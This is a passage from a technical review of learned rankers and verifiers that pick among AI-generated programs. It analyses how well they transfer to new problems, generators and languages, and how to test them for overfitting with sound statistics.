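| MBPP | 500 | 36.4% | 41.8% | 84.8% | 11% |

The gain on the APPS test set is small but probably real. It amounts to 35 problems, while the luck of a random draw from the same pools would typically shift the count by 13 at most. (One sentence in the paper gives the test result as 4.7%, but the table and the count of 35 both fit 4.5%.)

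The gain shrinks in the same way for the three weaker generators, each with a ranker trained on its own programs. Their rankers closed 14% to 23% of the gap on the validation set but roughly 4% to 6% on the test set. On HumanEval and MBPP they closed between 4% and 18%, and all did better than random choice. The rankers for the two GPT-Neo models reached 18% on HumanEval, which amounts to fewer than five extra problems solved for each model.

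Transfer to HumanEval and MBPP looks different when programs are sampled at temperature 0.2 instead of the 0.8 used in the table above. The ranker raised HumanEval from 35.2% to 42.7%, closing 22% of the gap, but lowered MBPP from 47.2% to 46.8%. Inala and colleagues attribute the MBPP result to the small gap between pass@1 and the ceiling, but that gap was 22.8 points, larger than on the APPS test set. The loss is only two problems, so it is safest to conclude that the ranker had no effect on MBPP.

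These runs also include a tougher baseline for the ranker, which is a single program drawn at low temperature. On MBPP, one program drawn at temperature 0.2 was correct 47.2% of the time, while the ranker's choice from 100 programs drawn at 0.8 was correct 41.8% of the time. On HumanEval, the figures were 35.2% and 32.3%. Lowering the temperature would have helped a user more than ranking 100 varied programs, though on HumanEval doing both worked best.

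### What could explain the fall

Several things changed between the validation and test results. The test problems are harder, and the validation set contains only problems that Codex could solve. Inala and colleagues also chose the ranker's settings on the validation set. The ranker may also have learned features specific to its training problems.

The solvability filter is the easiest of these to rule out as a cause of the fall in the share of the gap closed. On a problem with no correct candidate, random choice, the ranker and a perfect ranker all score zero, so adding such problems to a set shrinks all three figures by the same factor and leaves the share unchanged. On the roughly 1,200 test problems that Codex solved at least once, a random program is correct 15.8% of the time and the ranker's choice 18.7%, so the ranker still closes only 3% of the gap.

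The filter does affect the gain in percentage points, which fell from 13.6 to 0.7, a factor of about 19. Unsolvable problems account for a factor of 4, so something else must account for the remaining factor of almost 5.

Difficulty is part of it. Even without the filter, about 19% of Codex's programs for the training half of APPS were correct, compared with 3.8% for the test half. Such a change matters a great deal to a ranker whose own skill stays the same. Take one that accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones:

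- If 26% of 1,000 programs are correct, it accepts 208 correct and 74 wrong ones, so 74% of its acceptances are right.
- If 3.8% are correct, it accepts 30 correct and 96 wrong ones, so only 24% are right.

The ranker multiplies the odds that the chosen program is correct by 8 in both cases, but the starting odds are much lower in the second.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much CodeRanker should have lost. On the validation set, the odds that a program was correct rose from 26:74 for a random program to 39.6:60.4 for the ranker's choice, a factor of 1.87. Suppose the ranker multiplied the odds by 1.87 everywhere. Counting only problems with a correct candidate, and treating each as average, it would have closed these shares of the gap:

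| Problem set | Correct programs in solvable pools | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS validation | 26% | 18% (by construction) | 18% |
| APPS test | 16% | 12% | 3% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| MBPP | 43% | 27% | 11% |

On the APPS test set, the lower base rate explains a drop from 18% to about 12%, but not to 3%. The ranker would have gained some 120 problems instead of 35. HumanEval and MBPP are no harder for Codex than the validation problems, so the base rate predicts no drop there at all. HumanEval is too small to prove much, since the prediction is 21 extra problems and the ranker gained 10. On MBPP the prediction is about 66 and the ranker gained 27. (Allowing for the spread of difficulty within each set, as estimated from pass@5, changes the three predictions to 12%, 18% and 24%.)

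Results from a later ranker, Top Pass, also suggest that a low base rate doesn't have to reduce the gain so much. Lyu and colleagues report that on competition problems, the hardest group in the APPS test set, a random DeepSeek-Coder program was correct 4.3% of the time, close to Codex's 3.8% on the whole set. Top Pass raised this to 6.6%, and their retrained CodeRanker raised it to 6.0%. Both gains are more than twice CodeRanker's original 0.7 points, though the pools were twice as large and came from a different generator.

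Choosing settings on the validation set could have inflated the validation result. Inala and colleagues trained each ranker for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the best ranked pass@1 on that set. They then picked the best of five label schemes by the same measure. The choice of scheme matters little, because even the worst of the five reached 36.5% with Codex.

The effect of choosing the best-scoring version is harder to assess. If the ranker's true share on the validation set were 3%, its ranked pass@1 would be about 28.5%, which is 11 points below the reported figure. The standard error with 600 problems is 2 points, so the luckiest of 100 equally good, independent versions would typically score about 5 points too high. Successive versions of one network are far from independent, which would reduce this excess. Even after subtracting the full 5 points from the validation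 result, the predicted shares are 7%, 13% and 18%. The HumanEval result is then within the noise, but the APPS test and MBPP results are still lower than predicted.

The remaining possible causes are features specific to the training problems and anything else that made the new programs harder to judge. The validation problems were new to the ranker but came from the same half of APPS as its training problems, so the two sets could share websites, writing styles and typical solutions. Length may also play a role, since CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens and the end of a program that follows a long contest problem may be cut off. Worked examples in the problem statement are a less likely cause, because a new ranker that Inala and colleagues trained without them still reached 38.0% on the validation set. The published tables don't contain enough information to narrow these possibilities further.

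### Crashes are easier to recognise than wrong answers

The tables show that the ranker's skill at avoiding programs that crash carried over. On MBPP, it raised the share of chosen programs that ran without an error from 74.8% to 93.2%. That is 92 more programs that run, but only 27 more that are correct. Among the chosen programs that ran, the correct share fell from 49% to 45%. Some of this fall is expected, because the ranker replaces crashing programs mostly on problems where crashes are common, and those problems are probably harder. Still, the MBPP figures give no sign that the ranker could recognise programs that run but give wrong answers. On HumanEval, the correct share among chosen programs that ran rose slightly, from 34% to 37%.

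This makes sense, because an undefined variable is a mistake in any program. To detect a wrong answer, a ranker has to interpret the specific problem correctly. Inala and colleagues conclude from the HumanEval and MBPP results that generators make the same errors on different tasks. Their figures support this much better for crashes than for wrong answers.

### Training on contests, testing on simple tasks

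Lyu and colleagues provide further evidence that a ranker can help on a new problem set. They trained Top Pass on CodeContests and applied it to HumanEval, again without retraining. With 200 programs per problem from DeepSeek-Coder, a random choice was correct 60.0% of the time, the plain classifier's choice 62.8% and Top Pass's choice 64.6%. Top Pass's gain over a random choice is between seven and eight problems, so chance could account for it. The new problems were also much easier than the training problems. DeepSeek-Coder's pass@1 was 5.2% on CodeContests, so a far larger share of its programs was correct on HumanEval, which favored the ranker.

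The same paper reports a failure on MBPP that a change of problem set cannot explain, because Lyu and colleagues trained both rankers on MBPP's own training problems. On the test problems, the plain classifier scored 67.6%, below the 68.7% for random choice, while Top Pass scored 69.2%. When the user could test five programs, both rankers did worse than random choice. Five random programs included a correct one 81.0% of the time, compared with 79.6% for Top Pass's top five and 77.0% for the classifier's.

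One likely cause is that MBPP has fewer than 500 training problems. Sampling 200 programs for each gives many examples but little variety in the tasks. The pass@5 results probably also reflect similarity among the top-ranked programs. A ranker tends to give similar programs similar scores, so its top five may all contain the same mistake, while five random programs are more varied.

### Programs from a different generator

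The generator may change as well as the problems. A developer who replaces it with a newer model may keep the old ranker, which then has to rank programs unlike those in its training data. Inala and colleagues tested this on the APPS validation set by ranking Codex's programs with rankers trained on each generator's output.

| Ranker trained on programs from | Choice is correct | Choice runs |
|---|---|---|
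| No ranker | 26.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 27.3% | 81.8% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 26.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-J | 28.3% | 83.6% |
| Codex | 39.6% | 87.0% |

Here too, the ability to spot crashes carries over much better than the ability to spot wrong answers. The rankers trained on other generators' programs keep 70% to 80% of the improvement in how often the chosen program runs, but at most 17% of the improvement in how often it is correct.

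The comparison is not entirely fair, because the weaker generators supplied far fewer correct examples. But Inala and colleagues report the same pattern across all four generators. When rankers were trained on programs from a single generator, the best ranker for each generator was always the one trained on that generator's programs, and the worst were those trained on programs from a generator of very different size. This suggests that a mismatch between generators can hurt ranking even when the training set has many correct programs, as Codex's did.

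A recent ranker for coding agents was much less sensitive to which model produced its training attempts. Shum and colleagues trained versions of it on attempts by the model whose work it would later rank, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and on a mixture. The table shows each version's calibration error and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved when it chose among 32 attempts.

| Training attempts from | Flash: solved | Flash: calibration error | Max: solved | Max: calibration error |
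|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranker | 51.6% | – | 67.0% | – |
| The same model | 58.6% | 0.148 | 71.0% | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2% | 0.113 | 70.6% | 0.145 |
| Both | 59.6% | 0.033 | 70.2% | 0.082 |

Training only on Claude's attempts led to two fewer solved tasks out of 500 with either generator, a difference well within the noise. Shum and colleagues recommend the mixture for its balance across their measures. It has the highest AUC for both generators, but the three versions are about equally good at choosing an attempt.

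The source of the training tasks mattered at least as much. A version trained only on tasks from SWE-rebench reached 61.2% with Flash, while versions trained only on SWE-Gym or SWE-smith reached 58.8% and 58.4%, respectively. All three did clearly better than no selection, even though the test tasks came from another collection.

This ranker may have done better than CodeRanker for several reasons. It started from a 30-billion-parameter language model that had already learned a great deal about code, and it reads the output of the agent's own test runs. Both generators in its experiment were also strong, while CodeRanker was trained on weak generators and then applied to Codex. The finished SWE-RM also beat the other rankers on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, a model that had contributed no training data, reaching 48.8% compared with 44.6% for the next best ranker.

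### When the new generator is stronger

Generators improve quickly, so the usual change is from a weaker generator to a stronger one. Toshniwal and colleagues trained their small GenSelect models on solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and then had them choose among solutions by the 4B and 8B versions. They conclude that the gains generalise, and that the selector learns "a transferable notion of solution quality". For LiveCodeBench, their accuracies give these shares of the gap closed:

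| Who chose | Programs by 1.7B | Programs by 4B | Programs by 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, untrained | 10% | 0% | −2% |
| 1.7B model, trained on code | 28% | 5% | 7% |
| 1.7B model, trained on mathematics | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 4B model, untrained | 51% | 21% | 19% |
| 8B model, untrained | 64% | 29% | 22% |

On new problems, the code-trained selector loses about three quarters or more of its effect. With either of the stronger generators, it gains 0.7 points over choosing a program at random. It still beats the untrained model of the same size, so the claim of transfer has some support, but the effect for code is tiny.

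The mathematics results support the claim much better. On three sets of contest problems, the selector trained on mathematics closed 40% to 80% of the gap when choosing among its own generator's solutions, and 52% to 97% when choosing among those of stronger generators. The sets are small, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they show no general decline with the stronger generators.

The untrained 8B selector's share on LiveCodeBench also falls by more than half, even though it was not trained to select from any generator's programs. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from the programs themselves. A stronger generator solves the easy problems nearly every time, and the remaining gap consists of harder problems with more convincing mistakes. The code-trained selector's share falls further than the 8B model's in relative terms, so some of what it learned may also be specific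 to the weaker generator.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of a stronger generator from the effect of more convincing mistakes. They trained rankers on lists of programs written by smaller models from four families, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Every wrong program in these lists failed at least half its tests. One test set kept these conditions. A second used programs from larger models in the same families, such as Llama 3.1 70B, but the wrong programs still failed at least half their tests. A third used programs from the smaller models, but the wrong ones passed 70% to 90% of their tests. None of the test problems appeared in training.

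| Ranker | Same conditions | Stronger generators | Near-miss wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 49.6% | 46.1% | 40.7% |
| 7B | 74.8% | 67.3% | 53.1% |
| 14B | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% |
| Random choice | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |

The 14B ranker lost 4 points with stronger generators and 21 points with near misses. The stronger models were only moderately better than the weaker ones, so a bigger gap might cause a larger loss. But the experiment suggests that a new generator's style is a minor problem, and that a ranker does worse mainly because better generators make subtler mistakes. The first column also shows that a ranker can still work on completely new problems when they come from the same source as the training problems.

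The best ranker was trained on problems from a version of CodeContests, so its strong result on LiveCodeBench, described earlier, is a clear success on a different problem set. However, the programs it judged on LiveCodeBench came from an older, weaker generator.

### Between code and mathematics

Testing a verifier on a different subject is a more extreme test of transfer. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one verifier on programming problems from Codeforces and LeetCode and another on mathematics, then tested each on both subjects. Both verifiers started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For each problem, the verifier read one correct and one wrong solution and rated each −2, −1, 1 or 2. It was counted as right if it gave the correct solution the higher rating.

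The paper's aim was to improve GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples several verdicts on the same pair and reinforces those with a reward above the group's average. This can reinforce a wrong verdict if the others are worse. In one example from the paper, a wrong verdict has a reward of −1 and the group's average is −1.125, so GRPO treats the verdict as 0.125 better than expected. CoRPO compares each reward with the group's average or a threshold, whichever is higher. The threshold here is zero, so the same verdict counts as 1 worse than expected.

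| Trained on | Method | Right on code | Right on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GRPO | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Code | CoRPO | 65.5% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | GRPO | 47.0% | 63.0% |
| Mathematics | CoRPO | 47.2% | 61.5% |

CoRPO lowers the score on the training subject by about 1.5 points. It raises the code-trained verifier's score on mathematics by 1.5 points, but the mathematics-trained verifier's score on code by only 0.2. This is consistent with the idea that a training method can fit its own domain slightly too closely, though the differences are small. For code, the choice of training data matters far more than the choice of method. With GRPO, training on mathematics instead of code lowers the score on the code pairs by 20 points. The resulting score is below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because tied ratings count as wrong.

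Toshniwal and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Training on mathematics helped with code almost as much as training on code did, but training on code helped less with mathematics. The two studies differ in model size, task format and rewards, so it is unclear which pattern is typical. A developer can learn little from either study about moving from one set of programming problems to another, which is a smaller change.

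### Other languages and ready-made rankers

Most of these rankers judge Python programs. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter ranker on HumanEval-X, which has the HumanEval problems in five languages. They had trained it on pairs of correct and wrong programs for the same contest problem, and on pairs in which the wrong program was written for a different problem. In the test, the ranker chose among eight programs written by Qwen3-8B, and they compared it with Skywork, a general-purpose reward model.

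| Language | Random program | Skywork's choice | CodeScaler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 30.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| C++ | 28.0% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Java | 26.8% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| JavaScript | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Go | 21.4% | 24.4% | 25.0% |

The gains carry over to every language, and they are larger in C++ and Java than in Python. Zhu and colleagues say this is because the ranker learned functional correctness, which does not depend on syntax. But CodeScaler beats the general-purpose model by only about three problems in Java and at most about one in the other languages, so its training on code explains little of the gain. The 30.7% for Python is also oddly low for a 2025 model, since a 2021 version of Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample. Many of the failures may be formatting errors, which a ranker can spot without understanding the algorithm.

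*Themis* (2026) tested transfer between languages more directly by training versions of one ranker on different programming languages. The version trained on Python carried over better to other dynamically typed languages, which check the types of values while a program runs, while the version trained on Java did better on statically typed ones, which check types beforehand. Training on all languages worked best, but every version performed similarly across languages, so changing the language seems to do less harm than changing the kind of problem.

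A ready-made ranker can still fail badly on code. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, across five tasks. In six of them, all on MBPP+, wrong answers outweighed correct ones in the top eighth of scores. With three of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring program was 8 to 17 points worse than choosing one at random. One of the three, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large reward model can fail this way. A fourth model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and was 6 points worse with 32. The risk depended on the pairing of generator and reward model, so a reward model that works well with one generator may not work well with another.

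### Other agents' work on real repositories

A ranker for coding agents usually has to handle a new agent and new tasks at once. As described earlier, the SWE-Gym verifier did poorly on Qwen3-Coder's attempts, but this was only partly a failure to generalise, because most of those attempts exceeded the verifier's token limit.

Other ready-made rankers have done somewhat better on unfamiliar agents. The two that Sun and colleagues tested added about 4.5 points. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) applied three open rankers to its own new agents and also found significant gains, but all the results were well below the ceiling. The paper concludes that open rankers still can't distinguish good attempts from bad ones precisely enough to reach it. Which of the R2E-Gym and SWE-Lego rankers did better also varied from one agent to another.

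## Checking a ranker for overfitting

A ranker overfits if it does better on the problems its developers worked with than on new problems of the same kind. The network can learn features peculiar to its training problems, or the developers can try many versions and keep one that happened to do well on the problems they used to choose among them. CodeRanker's fall from 39.6% on validation problems to 4.5% on test problems was hard to explain afterwards because the test problems also differed in difficulty and source. A check planned in advance can separate these causes.

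### The steps in order

1. Divide the problems into three sets: one for training the ranker, one for choosing its settings and one for the final figure. The second set is needed because a network can memorise its training problems, and the third because the best of many versions on the second set is partly the luckiest. Copies of a problem from different collections belong in the same set.

2. Build the final set from problems published after the training data of both the generator and the model underneath the ranker. The first step controls only what the developers train on. A pretrained model may have read a problem and its solutions on the web, and could then recognise a correct program without working out why it is correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues, who kept their training and test problems strictly apart, acknowledge that their base models may still have met the problems before.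 The candidate programs, at least, were newly written.

3. Freeze everything before opening the final set. That means the version of the ranker, the prompt, the number of candidates, the temperature, the rule for ties, the treatment of unreadable answers and the main measure. Each choice made after seeing the results is another chance to pick a lucky one. If something has to change later, the final set has become a set for choosing settings, and the new version needs new problems.

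4. Score random choice and an untrained selector on the same pools. Random choice needs no actual draws, because its expected result is the pass@1 of the pools. The untrained selector can be the ranker's own base model with a prompt, and the difference between the two is what training added. A single program sampled at low temperature also belongs here, since it beat CodeRanker's choice on both HumanEval and MBPP.

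5. Calculate the share of the gap closed, with an interval that comes from resampling problems. The next subsection explains how.

6. Break the result down by difficulty, by number of candidates and by generator. An average can hide a ranker that helps only on easy problems, in small pools or with the generator it was trained on. Difficulty labels should be fixed in advance. With ten groups, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value (if the groups are independent), so a surprising result in one group needs a second test.

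7. Report how many versions were tried, what the system was allowed to know and what it cost. Emadi proposes a standard record for this, the "resource envelope", which lists development and running costs, access to information and the procedure behind a score. A ranker that sees hidden tests or a reference solution may get a fine score that no user could reproduce.

Top Pass on APPS is an example of the sixth step. Compared with random choice, it multiplies the odds of a correct choice by 1.28 on introductory problems, 1.22 on interview problems and 1.57 on competition problems, so there is no sign that the ranker gets worse as problems get harder. Its gain in points does shrink, from 6.0 to 2.5 to 2.3, but random choice is also correct less often on the harder problems.

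### Intervals over problems

A test set with 200 candidates for each of 165 problems contains 33,000 programs, but the sample size for estimating a ranker's accuracy on new problems is 165. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) states that, for best-of-N selection in general, the independent unit is a problem together with its whole pool of candidates. Adding candidates or repeating ratings within a pool does not add units.

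The interval comes from resampling the problems with replacement, as for the accuracy curve earlier, and keeping each problem's whole pool of programs. Pass@1, ranked pass@1, coverage and the share of the gap closed are recalculated for each resample. After several thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the shares is the interval. Two rankers can be compared by resampling the problems in the same way and recording the difference between the rankers each time.

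Resampling the share matters because the scores used to calculate it tend to rise and fall together. In the LiveCodeBench test by Venkatkrishna and colleagues, the best ranker chose correctly on 24.8% of 1,055 problems, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.6 points. The top of that interval, 27.4%, is above the 26.2% that a perfect ranker would have scored on the same pools, because a perfect ranker's score would also change with a different sample of problems. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many solvable problems the test set happens to contain, which has little to do with the ranker. The share of the gap closed, 87%, is much less sensitive to this. A rough calculation from the published rates gives it a standard error of about 3 points.

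Counting the wrong unit can make an interval far too narrow. In the same work, the test set of near-miss programs has 3,000 lists of candidates drawn from only 137 problems. The published interval for the 14-billion-parameter ranker, 66.8% plus or minus 0.7 points, treats the lists as independent. If lists from the same problem always succeeded or failed together, the interval would be almost five times as wide, or about 3.3 points either way. The correct margin is somewhere between these two. The ranker's 21-point loss on near misses is much larger than either margin, but differences of a point or two on this set may be due to chance.

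### Twenty versions of Top Pass

On CodeContests, Top Pass has a pass@1 of 9.7% when ranking DeepSeek-Coder's programs, compared with 7.3% for CodeRanker. Lyu and colleagues describe this in their abstract as a 32.9% relative improvement. The test set has 165 problems, so Top Pass solved 16 and CodeRanker solved 12.

An appendix gives results for 20 combinations of p and q, the fractions of correct and wrong programs that the ranking loss keeps. Converted from percentages to problems solved, they are:

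| | q = 0.4 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| p = 0.7 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| p = 0.8 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| p = 0.9 | 14 | **16** | 14 | 13 |
| p = 1.0 | 13 | 14 | 13 | 13 |

The result in the abstract, in bold here, is the highest of the 20. The average is 13.05 problems, or 7.9%, one problem more than CodeRanker. A third setting, the weight of the classification term, shows the same pattern. The ranker solves 16 problems with the published value of 0.3 and between 12 and 14 with the four alternatives.

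These results are on the 165 test problems. All the percentages are multiples of 1/165, and several can't be multiples of 1/117, so they don't come from the 117 validation problems. Lyu and colleagues write that they tuned p and q "on each benchmark" but don't say on which problems. They may have chosen the settings on the validation set and run the sweep afterwards to show how sensitive the method is to them, or they may have chosen the settings by test results. The tables are consistent with both. Either way, readers should expect Top Pass's performance on new problems to fall between the sweep's average and its maximum.

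The sweep gives mixed evidence about whether the best combination of settings is better in general. The four combinations next to it in the grid are the only four that solve 14 problems. This arrangement would be very unlikely if the differences were pure noise, so the settings probably have some effect. However, rankers with neighbouring settings are trained on nearly the same pairs of programs and tested on the same problems, so the same luck can affect all of them. A combination that was better in general should also do well when the user may test five programs, but the best one scores 14.5% there, and nine of the other 19 combinations score higher.

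### Is a lead of four problems real?

The standard error of a proportion is √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of problems. For an accuracy of 9.7% on 165 problems, the standard error is 2.3 points, about as large as the lead over CodeRanker. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 14%.

This overstates the uncertainty in the comparison, though, because both rankers chose from the same candidates. Problems that both solve, or both fail, say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the problems on which exactly one ranker is right. If the rankers are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. With n such problems, of which the less successful ranker wins m,

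p-value = 2 × Σ over i from 0 to m of C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

(capped at 1). The p-value is the chance of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, between equally good rankers.

The totals show that Top Pass won four more of these problems than CodeRanker, but not how many there were. If the split was 4 to 0, the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125. If it was 6 to 2, the value is 0.29, and for 8 to 4 it is 0.39. No split with a difference of four gets below 0.05. The smallest clean sweep that does is 6 to 0. (A common shortcut, the chi-squared version without a correction, would call 4 to 0 significant. With so few problems the exact formula is safer.)

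Programs with similar total scores can still differ on many individual problems. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes two programs whose scores were too close to rank, yet their results differed on 17 of 60 examples. Anyone who publishes a ranker should therefore publish its result on each problem, so that others can run the paired test.

A larger test set could settle the question for Top Pass. If the split was 6 to 2 and the same rates held elsewhere, a test would need about 640 problems to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. That is nearly four times as many as the CodeContests test set has. The APPS comparison is large enough, with 5,000 test problems, but it is unclear how the settings were chosen there.

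The evidence that Top Pass beats random choice is stronger. Random choice would solve 5.2% of the CodeContests problems, or 8.6 on average, and we can calculate how much that number varies by chance from the published pass@k figures. If a fraction r of a problem's candidates are correct, the variance of one random pick is r(1 − r). Averaged over problems, with 200 candidates each, this is almost exactly pass@2 minus pass@1. Here that is 7.9% minus 5.2%, or 2.7%, which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 problems over the whole set. Top Pass's reported 16 problems are 3.5 standard deviations above the random average, the average version in the sweep is 2.1 above, and CodeRanker, with 12 problems, is 1.6 above. So Top Pass almost certainly learned something useful, but its advantage over CodeRanker on this benchmark remains unproven.

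Venkatkrishna and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare their 21 rankers on the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. They found 37 pairs that differed significantly at the 5% level and 25 at the 1% level. They ignored the other differences when testing which easier-to-compute measures predict a ranker's success, so that they would not reward a measure for matching noise.

### A harder test set or an overfitted ranker

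A ranker's accuracy may fall on the final set because the problems are harder. Scoring the rejected versions of the ranker on that set, as well as the chosen one, tests this explanation. Harder problems lower every version's accuracy, while luck in the selection inflates only the chosen version's earlier score.

Bhat ran such a check on a related task. The method searches for small programs that chain language models and fixed operations, and keeps the one with the best score. Bhat chose a winner using 60 examples, half LiveCodeBench problems and half tool-calling tasks, then scored it on 73 new examples. The winner, the ranking and the pool of rival programs were fixed before the new scores came in. The last two rows compare the winner with the average over the 23 distinct behaviours in the pool.

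| | Code, old examples | Code, new examples | Tool calls, old | Tool calls, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 90.0% | 81.7% | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| Pool average | 63.9% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 50.2% |

Overall the winner fell 4.7 points, from 82.3% to 77.6%, while the pool fell 7.0 points on code and 8.3 on tool calls. Bhat concludes that difficulty caused the drop and names the source: the old code problems all came from AtCoder's contests for beginners, while the new ones included some from a harder series. (A little over a point of the winner's drop comes from the larger share of tool calls among the new examples.)

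The conclusion is sound for the combined score, but weaker for code. On code, the winner's score fell 8.3 points, slightly more than the pool's. Measuring the drop in points may also understate the winner's decline, because it started much higher. Its odds of success fell by half, from 9.0 to 4.5, while the pool's fell by a quarter. With about 30 code problems on each side, this is not strong evidence of overfitting, but a moderate amount could easily have gone unnoticed.

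For a ranker, the losing versions are the other label schemes, training ratios or checkpoints that the developers tried. Comparing the winner with them controls for luck in choosing it, but can't reveal a weakness that all the versions share from learning on the same training problems. The untrained selector from the fourth step can help detect such a weakness. If its share of the gap stays steady on the new problems while every trained version's share falls, the trained versions have probably learned something specific to the old problems. If the untrained selector's share falls just as much, the new candidates are harder to judge.

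### Scores that choose a winner can't grade it

The best-scoring of 20 settings tends to look better than it is, and so does the best of 20 candidates if it is graded by the same scores used to choose it. Shah and Li study this effect, the winner's curse, for judges whose ratings vary from one reading to the next, such as a language model that writes an analysis before each rating. The highest rating usually overstates its candidate's quality, and the average winning score can rise with the number of candidates even if all of them are equally good.

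Suppose a judge rates three programs three times each, and the true average rating of each program is 5:

| Program | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Choosing by the average and then reporting it gives 6 for A, one point too high. Shah and Li's method, Holdout, keeps one column back:

- Columns 1 and 2 select A, and column 3 grades it: 3.
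- Columns 2 and 3 select B, and column 1 grades it: 4.
- Columns 3 and 1 select A, and column 2 grades it: 7.

The estimate is the average of the three grades, 4.7. It misses 5 because nine noisy ratings contain limited information, but Shah and Li prove that it is right on average for a system that selects with two ratings per candidate. They also prove that if the system selects with all three, no formula using only these nine ratings can be right on average for every judge, though adding one fresh rating of the winner makes this possible.

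Avoiding the bias makes the estimate noisier. When all but one of K ratings are used for selection and the noise is Gaussian, the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while a method that tolerates some bias can achieve 1/K. The proofs also assume that the ratings are independent. A classifier such as CodeRanker gives the same program the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information. Even with an unbiased estimate of a judge's rating, the judge may be wrong about the program.

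Tests raise the same issue. In the earlier example, only 17% of the programs that passed the filtering tests were correct, but grading the chosen program with those same tests would give a score of 100%. The final grade has to come from tests that were not used in the selection.

The rotation can also help developers who have too few problems for separate sets. With 165 problems, they could make three groups of 55, choose the ranker's settings on two groups, test those settings on the third, and repeat until each group has been used once for testing. They never test settings on the problems used to choose them, and the average of the three scores estimates how well their method of choosing settings works with 110 problems.

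### Which measure to trust

Shum and colleagues also measured the AUCs of the two early rankers described earlier, which were almost equally good at selection although only one was usable as a reward for training an agent. The usable ranker's AUC was higher by 0.095. Shum and colleagues conclude that selection gains alone are a poor guide to a ranker's quality. That is right for training agents. For choosing one program, their results suggest the reverse, that AUC is a poor guide to selection gains:

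| Ranker | Flash: AUC | Flash: solved | Max: AUC | Max: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 51.6% | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.776 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.758 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 74.6% |

The DeepSWE verifier is an improved version of the R2E-Gym ranker that judges by reading. On Flash's attempts, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC is within 0.01 of SWE-RM's, but choosing with SWE-RM solves 54 more tasks. For both generators, the SWE-Gym verifier has a higher AUC than the DeepSWE verifier but chooses slightly worse. Most attempts were too long for the SWE-Gym verifier, so its AUC may cover a different set of attempts. A more general reason for the mismatch is that these AUCs compare attempts at different tasks. A ranker that only detects which tasks are easy can reach an AUC of 0.90 without being able to choose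 between two attempts at the same task.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested how well six measures predict which of two rankers is better at choosing among 16 programs. For the 37 pairs of rankers that differed significantly at this task, they counted how often each measure put the better ranker first, where random guessing would be right for about 18 pairs.

| Measure | Pairs in the right order (of 37) |
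|---|---|
| Agreement with the full order, lists of 2–5 programs | 37 |
| Picking the one correct program, lists of 2–5 | 35 |
| RM-Bench, all subjects | 34 |
| RM-Bench, code only | 33 |
| Themis's code benchmark, all criteria | 29 |
| Themis's code benchmark, correctness only | 26 |

The first measure is Kendall's τ. The ranker compares every pair of programs in a list, and the number of wins determines each program's place in the order. τ is the number of pairs in the same order as their test results, minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs (with a correction for ties). RM-Bench and the Themis benchmark test only whether a ranker can pick the better of two answers.

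Such benchmarks may predict less partly because a single comparison is much easier than selection. A ranker that is right in 90% of pairs would place a correct program above 15 wrong ones only 21% of the time if its errors were independent. They aren't, so the real figure would be higher. The two best measures also had an advantage because they come from contest problems like those in the selection test, while the Themis benchmark covers other kinds of code. And the 37 pairs involve only 21 rankers and one generator.

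Kendall's τ leaves out comparisons without a verdict, so a ranker can score well on it even when most of its answers are unreadable. This happened with the small ranker described earlier, whose τ was among the better ones for its size even though it picked the correct program less often than chance. Venkatkrishna and colleagues advise reporting the share of readable answers alongside τ.

All these measures are substitutes for ranked pass@1 and the share of the gap closed on full pools, built with the intended generator and number of candidates. Those two are preferable when it is practical to build such pools. AUC within each problem can help explain a bad result, and calibration matters if the system will reject programs below a certain score or use the scores as rewards.

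### A test set that wore out

SWE-RM's main results come from the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Shum and colleagues also used the same tasks to guide their final recipe, comparing five ratios of correct to wrong examples, five context lengths, three mixtures of generators and seven combinations of training sources.

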